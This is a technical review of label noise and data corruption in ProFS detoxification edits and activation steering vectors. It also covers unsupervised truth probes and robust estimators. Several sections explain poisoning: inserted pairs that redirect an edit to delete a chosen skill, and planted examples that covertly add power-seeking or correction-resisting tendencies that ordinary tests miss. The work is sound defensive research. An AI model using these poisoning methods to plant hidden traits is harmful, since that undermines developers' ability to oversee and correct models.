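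Uppaal and colleagues interpreted the directions by computing which words each one makes more likely. In GPT-2, μ raises the probability of commas, "the" and "and". After μ is removed, the two strongest directions raise the probability of swear words and insults, the third of words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth of words such as "nation" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues set k = 2 for GPT-2 and k = 10 for the larger models, using an automatic estimate followed by cross-validation.

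They justify the steps with a factor model, which splits the vectors of a toxic text x⁺ and its non-toxic counterpart x⁻ into parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + c + noise,  x⁻ = a⁻μ + c + noise.

The columns of B are the toxic directions, f gives the amount of each in the text, and c is the context that both texts share. Subtraction cancels c and the projection in step 2 removes μ, which leaves the toxic part plus noise. For a single toxic direction and independent normal noise, the bound on the error in the estimated direction falls roughly as 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of the vectors.

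*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested silencing the individual weight vectors that produce toxic words. Silencing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of many vectors, so the remaining ones can still add up to a toxic direction. Removing the direction itself prevents this within the edited layers.

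### Results on GPT-2

Uppaal and colleagues gave each model 1,199 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. GPT-2 medium scored 48.0% before any change, about 36% after DPO on 2,000 pairs, and 26.8% after ProFS on 500 pairs. ProFS reduced general ability slightly more than DPO did. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 after ProFS and to 29.9 after DPO.

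With only 50 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity to 30.6% and DPO to 47.4%. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data to do as well. But DPO had almost stopped improving by 500 pairs, with toxicity at 37.6% for both 500 and 1,000 pairs and about 36% for 2,000, so it might never have reached 30.6% with more pairs. Uppaal and colleagues also trained DPO with only one set of default hyperparameters and stopped when the validation loss levelled off, so it might have done better with different settings.

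Step 2 was essential because without it, the edit removed the direction that carries commas and common words. Toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so the low toxicity score was useless. For example, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb".

The choice of layers mattered as much. The 26.8% toxicity came from editing layers 15 to 24, the top ten. Editing layers 1 to 10 with the same method raised toxicity to 74.6%, far above the unedited model's.

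To test the effect of label noise, Uppaal and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels on 500 pairs and averaged three runs at each flip rate.

| Labels flipped | DPO: toxicity | DPO: share of its reduction left | ProFS: toxicity | ProFS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 100% | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 10% | 42.1% | 57% | 26.5% | 32.2 |
| 20% | 44.6% | 33% | 26.7% | 32.1 |
| 30% | 45.8% | 21% | 26.8% | 32.1 |
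| 40% | 48.0% | 0% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| 50% | 51.4% | none | 28.2% | 32.0 |

ProFS's results varied more between runs than its averages did between flip rates, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.5 points. DPO lost 43% of its effect at a flip rate of 10%, where a mean difference would shrink by only 20%. At a flip rate of 50%, DPO left the model more toxic than before training, which is odd because labels without information should not, on average, make the model more or less toxic.

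Uppaal and colleagues also tested other detoxification methods under what they call the highest possible noise. For DPO and ProFS, they flipped half of the labels. For DExperts, which steers a model with one expert trained on clean text and one trained on toxic text, they swapped the two experts, and toxicity rose from 13.9% to 88%. This comparison is unfair to DExperts because a complete swap reverses the training signal, which for DPO would be equivalent to flipping every label.

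### Why flips have no effect

The directions that ProFS keeps are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix TᵀT. Leaving step 2 aside for a moment, this is a sum of products over all pairs:

M = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + v_nv_nᵀ.

Flipping a label turns v into −v, and (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ, so M stays exactly the same. This holds however many labels are flipped and whether or not the flips are random. M is therefore unchanged even if the flips come from annotators who favour long answers or from an adversary who can flip any number of labels.

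With step 2 the matrix becomes QMQ, where Q = I − μμᵀ/|μ|². The proof by Uppaal and colleagues treats Q as fixed, but μ is the average of the texts labelled non-toxic, so flipping labels adds toxic texts to that average. This hardly matters in practice, because the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction at every layer of GPT-2. Suppose both averages have a length of about 10 and differ by 0.5 in a perpendicular direction. Flipping half of the labels at random then tilts μ by about 1.4 degrees, and flipping all of them tilts it by about 2.9 degrees. If μ were instead the average of all the texts, toxic and non-toxic, it wouldn't depend on the labels at all.

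Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) lacks this immunity because it first subtracts the average difference vector, which depends on the labels. For example, suppose four pairs have the difference vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate is again relevance and the second length. The squares add up to 36 for relevance and 4 for length, so the principal direction without centering is relevance. Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), removes all variation in relevance, so PCA returns length. If one pair of each kind is flipped, the mean becomes zero and PCA returns relevance. In this example, PCA therefore gives the wrong answer with perfect labels and the right one with labels that carry no information. More generally, under the covariance formula from the previous section, random flips at rate ε make the preference contribute 4ε(1 − ε)μμᵀ to the covariance, where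 μ is now the mean difference before flipping. This contribution is zero for clean labels and largest at a flip rate of 50%.

### What takes the place of the labels

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which texts are toxic, yet ProFS still cut toxicity by almost 20 points. The information must come from how Lee and colleagues built the pairs. They matched every text with one that has the same opening and differs mainly in toxicity, so toxicity dominates the differences whichever text is subtracted from the other. Someone with the 500 pairs but no labels could compute nearly the same edit.

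This also limits an objection in *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025), which warns that ProFS depends on toxicity classifiers to label its texts and will inherit their errors. Swapping the two texts of a pair does no harm, but a classifier's errors can do a lot of harm when it decides which texts enter the dataset.

Uppaal and colleagues mention in a footnote that flipping 100% of the labels returns ProFS to its original behaviour. So if someone reversed every label to ask for a more toxic model, they would get the less toxic one. This is because the projection P contains each direction twice, as uuᵀ, which is the same for u and −u. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an MLP output of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along it, and removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6). An output of (−2, −1) has a component of −2, and removing it leaves (−0.8,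 0.6). The edit removes the component whether it is positive or negative, and the decomposition doesn't identify which sign is toxic.

Removing the direction is tolerable for toxicity because, in the factor model, toxic text has an extra component that non-toxic text lacks, so deleting it moves the model towards the non-toxic side. But the other end of the axis may not be neutral. Duan and colleagues found that some vectors in Qwen3 looked harmless by their similarity to a toxicity detector but produced swear words when given a negative weight.

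The description of ProFS as a denoised version of DPO's first step fits less well once labels flip. With clean labels the two are clearly related. Uppaal and colleagues found that a substantial part of DPO's first gradient lies in the toxic subspace, and that this part grows with the number of pairs. But DPO's first step follows a mean difference, which shrinks to zero in expectation when 50% of the labels are flipped and reverses when all of them are. The ProFS edit doesn't change, because it uses the same axis without a direction along it.

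### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already tried using a principal direction without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote each one with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", and subtracted the model's activations for the "No" version from those for the "Yes" version. The right answer was "Yes" for about half of the questions, so about half of the differences pointed towards truth and the rest pointed away from it, as in a preference dataset with a flip rate of 50%.

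All the "Yes" versions share a word that the "No" versions lack, so Burns and colleagues first subtracted each group's average. Then they took the principal direction of the differences between the two versions of each question. Across five models and ten datasets, this direction classified 70.1% of answers correctly. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident probabilities that add up to one. It classified 71.2% correctly, and a logistic regression trained on the correct labels classified 83.7%.

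None of these unsupervised methods shows which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one, which requires the correct answers. They also sketch a way to identify the ends without those answers. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the end where it falls is the false one. A similar method might work for toxicity, because a text with one toxic half is toxic, but it would not work for a preference between brisk and leisurely styles.

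Subtracting the group averages is safe only when right answers are evenly split between "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is always right, the difference between the averages contains the truth, and the subtraction removes it, as in the PCA example above. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. When every solution was wrong, it did as well as on the balanced set or better. This surprised the researchers, and it doesn't follow from the algebra.

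### When the strongest difference is something else

The principal direction is the one along which the difference vectors have the most energy, whatever that energy represents. If half of the difference vectors are (1, s) and half are (1, −s), with relevance as the first coordinate and length as the second, their mean is (1, 0) for any s. The principal direction is relevance if s is below 1 and length if it is above, so a slight increase in the spread of lengths can turn it by 90 degrees. In the three pairs at the start of this report, the principal direction was length, so an edit like ProFS would have removed length and left relevance unchanged.

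In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) produced the same failure in language models. They had the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla judge film reviews and added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. PCA on the differences then sorted the reviews almost entirely by that word, and its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave a random verdict as her opinion. PCA then recovered Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

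The result with random words is also evidence against the factor model behind ProFS, which treats a representation as a sum of independent parts. Both versions of a question ended with the same word, so under the factor model, subtraction should have cancelled that word along with the rest of the shared context. It evidently didn't, so the word must have changed how the language model represented the contrast between "positive" and "negative".

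Farquhar and colleagues also showed that the consistency condition in CCS does not single out knowledge. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of the questions, giving the "Yes" version a probability of 1 where the property holds and 0 where it doesn't, and the "No" version the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and are fully confident, so the loss is as low as it can be. Removing the strongest direction and taking the next doesn't help, because, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the second most prominent feature need not be the wanted one either.

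Canavan and colleagues looked for such failures with less artificial features. Adding a remark that some character agreed with one of the two proposed solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. PCA alone sorted political statements by the speaker's leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true, although a weighted combination of many principal components avoided this. On comments from news sites, PCA tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt asked about explicitness. Toxicity may therefore be an unusually favourable test for ProFS, since it tends to be the dominant feature.

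Answer length can also be the strongest difference in a set of preference pairs, in which case the ProFS decomposition will return it without any sign of trouble. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of their study, Canavan and colleagues name answer length as one reason the methods they studied had trouble telling safe from malicious computer commands. They warn that a failure like this may go unnoticed without correct labels to check against.

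### Newer models and a word list

Duan and colleagues repeated ProFS on newer models and found that the strongest direction often doesn't represent toxicity, even when it is computed from toxicity pairs. In Qwen3-0.6B, the strongest direction at layers 21 and 22 favours swear words. At layer 12, however, it favours fragments such as "ratified" and "municip", and at layer 27 words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". They suggest that these layers represent toxicity weakly, so the strongest direction mostly reflects noise from a limited sample.

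GLOSS collects candidate directions from all layers and scores each one by how many of the words it promotes are on a list of bad words. It then combines the high-scoring directions into one subspace and removes that subspace from the weights. The subspace takes up less than 1% of the dimensions of the space, according to *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier paper on the method.

The word list provides some evidence of what a direction means, which the decomposition alone does not. Without the list, GLOSS left Qwen3-8B with a toxicity of 0.31 instead of 0.13 on the multilingual prompt set PolyglotoxicityPrompts, and a perplexity of 15.2 instead of 11.4. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect on toxicity, so the benefit comes from the pairs and not from projection itself. However, a word list only works for preferences that show in single words. Duan and colleagues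 suggest that other signals, such as a classifier's score, could replace it.

They also compared ProFS on 500 pairs with DPO on 2,000. In the table, "English" stands for RealToxicityPrompts and "multilingual" for PolyglotoxicityPrompts. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Model | English: DPO | English: ProFS | Multilingual: DPO | Multilingual: ProFS | Perplexity: DPO | Perplexity: ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
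| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 15.2 | 18.8 |

ProFS gave the lower toxicity in five of the eight comparisons and the higher perplexity on all four models. Its lead on toxicity was much narrower than on GPT-2, and its perplexity suffered more. *A Data-Centric Approach* suggests that perplexity rises because a toxic subspace may also carry neutral or contextual information, which the projection deletes.

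### Replaced data

Flipping labels leaves M unchanged, but adding new texts changes it. Each difference vector adds the square of its length to the energy, so a single long one can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose each of 500 clean pairs has a toxic component of 1, which gives the toxic direction an energy of 500. One inserted pair with a difference vector of length 23 at right angles to toxicity adds 529, so its direction becomes the principal direction. It would tilt the mean difference by less than 3 degrees. If the model's features limit the inserted vectors to a length of 2, an attacker needs 126 of them, a fifth of the enlarged dataset, and these would tilt the mean by 27 degrees.

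ProFS removes several directions at once, so with k = 2 it would still remove toxicity if an attacker's direction pushed it into second place. It would also remove the attacker's direction. Attackers may find this more useful than protecting toxicity, since they could choose something for the edit to delete, such as a skill. The experiment without step 2 gives an idea of how much damage losing one important direction can do. Capping the length of every difference vector before the decomposition would help against a few long corrupted vectors, much as robust mean estimators limit the effect of outliers on an average. It would do little against many corrupted vectors of normal length.

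### Preferences that need something added

Annotators often prefer a response because it adds something, such as a clearer explanation, a source or an answer to the question. If that addition is also the strongest difference between the preferred and rejected responses, ProFS will delete the quality that the annotators rewarded.

One experiment seems to contradict this. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to Mistral 7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, where GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. These answers presumably contain much that the rejected ones lack. Yet a language model judge preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. Perhaps the rejected answers, many of them harmful, contributed most of the energy.

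The lead over DPO is small, and Uppaal and colleagues give no margin of error. If the test used 500 prompts, sampling error alone would be nearly 4 points either way. The original Mistral 7B is also a weak baseline, because it had no training in answering questions.

The judge's preferences are another concern. In one example from a separate dataset, a user asks how to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords. The original model says that it can't be done and talks about encryption. The edited model says "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed", then adds that the user will probably get caught. The judge chose the edited model's answer. On that dataset, the edited model's win rate over the original ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. Uppaal and colleagues did not flip any labels in these experiments, so the evidence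 that the method is immune to flipped labels comes only from the toxicity experiments on GPT-2.

Adding a direction, unlike removing one, requires choosing its sign, and the labels can help with that. One could take the axis from the decomposition and choose its sign by a majority vote over the pairs, according to which way the labelled winners lie. This requires far less information from the labels than estimating a whole vector. Suppose the axis, with the correct sign, ranks 90% of correctly labelled pairs properly, and 30% of the labels flip at random. It then agrees with 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the labels. With 100 pairs, the chance that the vote fails to favour the correct sign is less than one in a thousand. At a flip rate of 50%, the vote is no better than chance. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip needs about 40 of the 100 to reverse the vote.

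## Steering vectors computed from corrupted examples

A developer can change a model's behaviour without training it by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. This steering vector is usually a mean difference, the average activation on answers that show some behaviour minus the average on answers that don't. Steering depends on the labels much more than ProFS does, because they determine both the vector's direction and its length. Randomly flipped labels mostly shorten the vector, which a higher steering strength can offset. Examples of a different behaviour change the vector's direction, which adjusting the strength can't correct.

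The plain mean difference has held up well against other ways of computing the vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), another paper by Im and Li, considers an idealised case in which every positive activation equals its negative counterpart plus one fixed vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, while several other methods often don't. Correcting for covariance, which helped on some of the classification data above, seems to make steering worse. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) steered models towards complying with harmful requests, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Gemma-2-27B complied with 92 of 100 test requests when steered with the mean difference, and with 68 when steered with the covariance-corrected direction. Pham and colleagues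 suspect that a reliable covariance estimate would need many more examples.

### Three models and six behaviours

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted the examples and measured the effect on steering. They used instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They tested six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. Each example is a question with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour, so it has the form of a preference pair with "shows the behaviour" in place of "better".

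For each behaviour, Anderson and colleagues used 800 pairs to compute the vector and 200 to test it. At one layer of the model, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer, subtracted one average from the other, multiplied the difference by a strength α, and added the result to the model's activations. A positive α induces the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs and averaged the results of three runs, each with different pairs corrupted.

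The score is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over the test questions. Logits are the raw numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and a difference of 2 makes the first answer about seven times as likely as the second. Anderson and colleagues also counted how often the model chose the answer that shows the behaviour, and had a language model rate some free-form answers from 0 to 10. These two measures gave similar but noisier results.

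Anderson and colleagues tested six behaviours that all steer well on clean data, so the results may not carry over to behaviours that hardly respond to steering. They also tuned the steering strength once, on the clean vector, and kept it fixed for every corrupted version. A corrupted vector that points the right way but is shorter will therefore score badly.

Before corrupting any text, they inserted artificial activations, 30% of the total, to turn the vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew but still worked at moderate angles, so the useful directions form a cone around the clean vector. Results varied a lot between runs, and in some cases a turned vector steered better than the clean one. Braun (2026) also found that steering tolerates some error in the direction, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He computed vectors for the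 same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, and they performed about equally well despite pointing in noticeably different directions.

### Random text and flipped labels

In the mildest corruption, Anderson and colleagues replaced pairs with random strings of characters of similar length. Replacing even 40% of the pairs had little effect on steering for most behaviours. Flipping labels did more harm. For most behaviours, steering still worked when 10% to 20% of labels were flipped, but it lost much of its effect at higher rates.

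Replacing a share p of the pairs with random strings multiplies the steering vector's expected length by 1 − p, because a random pair adds nothing to the mean difference on average. Flipping a share p instead multiplies it by 1 − 2p, as with any mean difference, because each flipped pair removes one correct pair and cancels another.

| Share of pairs corrupted | Length left after random text | Length left after flips |
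|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 40% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% |

By this estimate, 40% random text does as much damage as 20% flips, which fits both the reported thresholds and the measured geometry. Both kinds of corruption hardly changed the steering vector's angle to the clean vector, but they reduced its length along the clean vector, and flips reduced it much more.

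In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the intended behaviour and the second represents everything else. Five pairs have the difference vector (4, 1) and five have (4, −1), so the clean steering vector is their mean, (4, 0). If the labels of two pairs of the first kind and one of the second are flipped, the mean becomes (1.6, −0.2). Its length drops from 4 to 1.61, but it turns by only 7 degrees. With α raised by a factor of 2.5, the model receives (4, −0.5), which is close to the original vector.

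With 800 pairs instead of ten, the second coordinate would stray less, but real activations have thousands of such coordinates, and their errors add up. By the earlier sample-size rule, 800 pairs are equivalent to about 128 clean ones at a flip rate of 30% and 32 at 40%. Braun compared vectors computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9 (an angle below 26 degrees), and 150 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 (below about 18 degrees). So at a flip rate of 30% the direction should still be usable for most behaviours, and at 40% it becomes doubtful for some.

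Much of the measured harm from flips therefore comes from keeping the strength fixed. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes the strength would be almost unaffected by this kind of corruption, although they infer this from the geometry and did not test it. Tuning requires test questions, some of which may also be mislabeled. A flipped test label reverses the sign of that question's contribution to the score, so random flips at a rate below 50% shrink the expected score by the same factor at every strength and leave the best strength unchanged.

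Tuning the strength can help only so much, because a higher strength multiplies the errors in the other coordinates along with the signal. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the strength rose, the behaviour grew stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Vectors computed from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those computed from many could be used at higher ones. Flipped labels reduce the effective number of examples but also call for a higher strength, so they narrow the range in which tuning can help.

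### Examples of another behaviour

The most damaging corruption replaced some of the pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours. These pairs are correctly labelled for their own behaviour, so nothing about them looks broken. If a is the clean steering vector, b the vector for the planted behaviour and p the share of planted pairs, the result is on average

(1 − p) a + p b.

Let a be (4, 0) as before, and let b be (0, 4), an unrelated behaviour of equal strength. With 30% of the pairs planted, the steering vector becomes (2.8, 1.2), which has length 3.05 and is turned 23 degrees from a. Raising the strength until the first coordinate is back at 4 gives (4, 1.7). This restores the intended behaviour but also strengthens the planted one, because the ratio between the two coordinates is the same at any strength. The scaled vector is also longer than the original, at 4.35 instead of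 4, so it reduces coherence a little more.

How far the vector turns depends on how the two behaviours are related. Anderson and colleagues measured this relation by the cosine between the two behaviours' clean steering vectors. The table continues the example with 30% planted pairs and three possible planted behaviours, each with a vector of length 4. The last three columns give the push along the planted behaviour's direction.

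| Planted vector | Cosine | Resulting vector | Turn | Planted push: clean | Planted push: corrupted | Planted push: after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.4, 3.2), opposed | −0.6 | (2.08, 0.96) | 25° | −2.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| (0, 4), unrelated | 0 | (2.8, 1.2) | 23° | 0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| (3.2, 2.4), similar | 0.8 | (3.76, 0.72) | 11° | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Planting pairs that show an opposed behaviour weakens the intended behaviour the most, cutting the vector's first coordinate from 4 to about 2. It also removes most of the clean vector's suppression of the opposed behaviour. Above 37.5% planted pairs, the vector in this example begins to promote the opposed behaviour. Planting pairs that show a similar behaviour barely changes the vector, but the clean vector already promoted that behaviour.

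The experiments largely followed this pattern. When examples of coordinating with other AIs were corrupted with examples of resisting correction, an opposed behaviour (a cosine of −0.67), the intended behaviour weakened and the planted one strengthened. Changes were smaller and less regular for similar behaviours, such as coordinating with other AIs and seeking power (0.80). In several cases the planted examples improved the intended behaviour as well as strengthening the planted one. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this may be because a set of related concepts generalises better.

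Some of the cosines are puzzling, such as the −0.57 between the vectors for resisting correction and seeking power, two traits that one might expect to go together. The vectors may therefore reflect other features of the datasets, such as the style of the questions, as well as the behaviours they are named after.

The planted trait could be hard to notice. The intended behaviour changes little up to about 20% corruption, so a developer who tests only that behaviour would see nothing wrong. A general test would not help much either, because corrupted vectors scored close to clean ones on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The attack failed in a few of the combinations on Mistral and OLMo, where planting examples lowered the intended behaviour's score without raising the planted one's.

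### The Lee-Valiant estimator

Because a steering vector is a difference between two averages, a developer can replace each average with a robust mean estimator and leave the rest of the procedure as it is. The one that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, adapted it to small datasets. In their simplified version it has three steps:

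1. Take half of the examples and compute a provisional centre. To do so, divide them into ten groups, average each group, and take the median of the ten averages in every coordinate.
2. Measure how far every example lies from this centre and discard the farthest ones. The share to discard is the share of examples that one expects to be corrupted.
3. Average the examples that are left, excluding the half used in the first step.

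Suppose 100 activations are labelled positive, and we measure only their coordinate along the intended behaviour. Genuine positives lie at 2 and genuine negatives at −2. With a flip rate of 20%, 80 points lie at 2 and 20 at −2, so the plain average is 1.2. If the flipped examples are spread evenly over the groups, the provisional centre is also 1.2. The genuine examples are 0.8 from this centre and the flipped ones 3.2, so discarding the farthest 20% removes exactly the flipped ones and leaves an average of 2. The negative class works the same way, so the difference between the two averages returns from 2.4 to its uncorrupted value of 4.

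Unlike a check on the length of difference vectors, the Lee-Valiant estimator can detect some flipped labels, because it measures each vector's distance from a centre that most of the correct examples have already shifted towards themselves.

Genuine and flipped examples are much harder to separate in a real model, because activations also vary in thousands of other coordinates. Suppose this variation puts every example another 10 units away from the centre, at right angles to the direction of the intended behaviour. The distances are then 10.0 for genuine examples and 10.5 for flipped ones. If those 10 units vary by a few per cent from text to text, the estimator will discard many genuine examples and keep many flipped ones.

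Anderson and colleagues found that the method still helped. With random text, it matched the vector computed from the clean pairs alone, up to 30% corruption. With flipped pairs, it came close to that vector's performance except at 40% corruption, mainly by restoring the steering vector's length, as the angle was about the same as without the method. With opposed behaviours, it removed most of the damage to the intended behaviour and most of the gain in the planted one. On clean data, it barely reduced performance.

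The estimator requires the expected share of corrupted examples as an input. Anderson and Phillips generally set this input to the true share, which a developer wouldn't know. Setting it too high discards good examples, and on clean data the error grew noticeably as they raised it.

The other reservation is that Lee and Valiant's theoretical guarantee covers honest samples that happen to include extreme values, but not planted samples. Even for honest samples, the loosest settings the theorem allows require about 28 billion of them, of which the method discards 3.7 million. Lee and Valiant did not try to find smaller constants, so the method may well work with far less data, but the support for using it on 800 examples comes from experiments.

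### Discarding the wrong examples

The Lee-Valiant estimator discards examples far from the centre, but planted examples of a similar behaviour may lie close to it. When Anderson and colleagues corrupted a set of wealth-seeking examples with power-seeking ones, the estimator's vector ended up closer to the power-seeking vector than the plain mean difference did. They conclude that the estimator had treated genuine examples as outliers.

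For the similar behaviour in the table, planting 30% of the pairs turns the plain vector by 11 degrees. In the worst case, an estimator that expects 30% corruption discards only genuine pairs. The planted share then rises from 30 in 100 to 30 in 70, or 43%, the vector becomes (3.66, 1.03), and the angle grows to 16 degrees. For most similar behaviours in the study, the estimator still reduced the planted behaviour, though it often weakened the intended one slightly.

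Anderson and Phillips had seen the same weakness in artificial data. They planted a tight cluster of points as far from the true mean as a typical genuine point, so distance could not distinguish the two. At high corruption levels, the Lee-Valiant estimator seemed to do even worse than the plain average. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose examples that exploit this weakness.

### Estimators that changed little

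Anderson and colleagues also tried three other estimators that had done well elsewhere or are standard choices. Most gave almost the same vector as the plain average.

The Lee-Valiant estimator gets its provisional centre from median-of-means, which works if most of its ten groups contain no bad examples. When 10% of 800 examples are corrupted, shuffling the file puts about eight of the 80 bad examples in each group. This shifts all ten averages, and therefore their median, in the same way.

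Coordinate-wise pruning removes the most extreme values in each coordinate separately, so it can miss a planted behaviour that isn't extreme in any single coordinate. For example, a shift of length 4 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a typical number for these models, changes each coordinate by only about 0.06.

Quantum entropy scoring looks for directions in which the data varies more than it should, gives each example a score for its part in that variation, and removes the highest scorers. On steering data it often found no outliers at all. Anderson and colleagues blame the shape of the data, which doesn't follow the normal distribution that the method assumes, and the fact that there are more dimensions than examples. The second problem shows in the threshold that Anderson and Phillips derived for small samples. With n examples in d dimensions, the method starts removing examples only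 when the variance in some direction exceeds

(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

times its normal value. For 4,096 dimensions and 800 examples, this is about 13. The threshold has to be so high because a small sample in many dimensions varies strongly in some directions by chance alone, and planted examples can hide below it.

The estimator normally works on the positive and negative activations separately. Anderson and colleagues also tried subtracting within each pair first and then taking a robust mean of the differences. The order does not affect the plain average, but with the robust estimators, subtracting first usually removed less of the corruption. This is surprising, because the subtraction cancels much of what the two answers share, such as the question, and should make a flipped pair stand out more.

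To test whether too little data caused the problem, the researchers repeated two experiments with 8,068 training pairs, about ten times as many as before. One used flips, and the other mixed power-seeking examples into those for resisting correction. The results varied less between runs, but the corruption did as much damage as before, and the Lee-Valiant estimator again repaired only part of it. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't change the expected vector (1 − p)a + pb or lengthen a vector that flips have shortened.

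An estimator that works well on one kind of data may not work well on another. Anderson and Phillips averaged the representations of the word "field" in sentences about farmland, after replacing some of them with sentences about fields of study. Quantum entropy scoring, with an added rule to stop it from removing too much, nearly recovered the clean average in all four language models. The Lee-Valiant estimator did so in three. On pictures of cats mixed with dogs, quantum entropy scoring still worked, but the Lee-Valiant estimator lost its advantage.

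### Noise that nobody planted

Steering vectors can be unreliable even when nobody has tampered with the examples. Braun found that steering works best when the difference vectors of individual pairs point in similar directions. When their directions vary more, the steering vector has less effect on average and pushes the model the wrong way on more test questions. He attributes this to behaviours that no single direction represents well.

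Flipped labels would also lower agreement, because each flip reverses the sign of the cosine between a pair's difference vector and the steering vector. At a flip rate of 30%, the average cosine would fall to 40% of its clean value even if the steering vector kept its direction. A developer therefore can't tell from low agreement alone whether the labels are bad or the behaviour is hard to steer. The spread of the cosines may help, because the flipped pairs should form a separate group below zero if the clean pairs agree strongly.

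The length of the vector is less informative, and a short vector doesn't prove that labels were flipped. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (correlation −0.05). Braun did find that separation predicts success, but he divided it by the spread of the activations. In Bas and Novak's experiments, the raw difference also shrank as they added examples, while steering improved.

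A few extreme activations can distort an average too. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the plain mean of activations with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. The two agreed closely on 15 of 19 models. On the other four, all image models or text encoders, a small number of tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long, and on three of these it also pointed in a clearly different direction. A steering vector is the difference between two means, so a distortion would cancel unless it affected them unevenly. The geometric median protects against such extreme values, but Anderson and Phillips found it about as bad as the plain average against a planted cluster at an ordinary distance.

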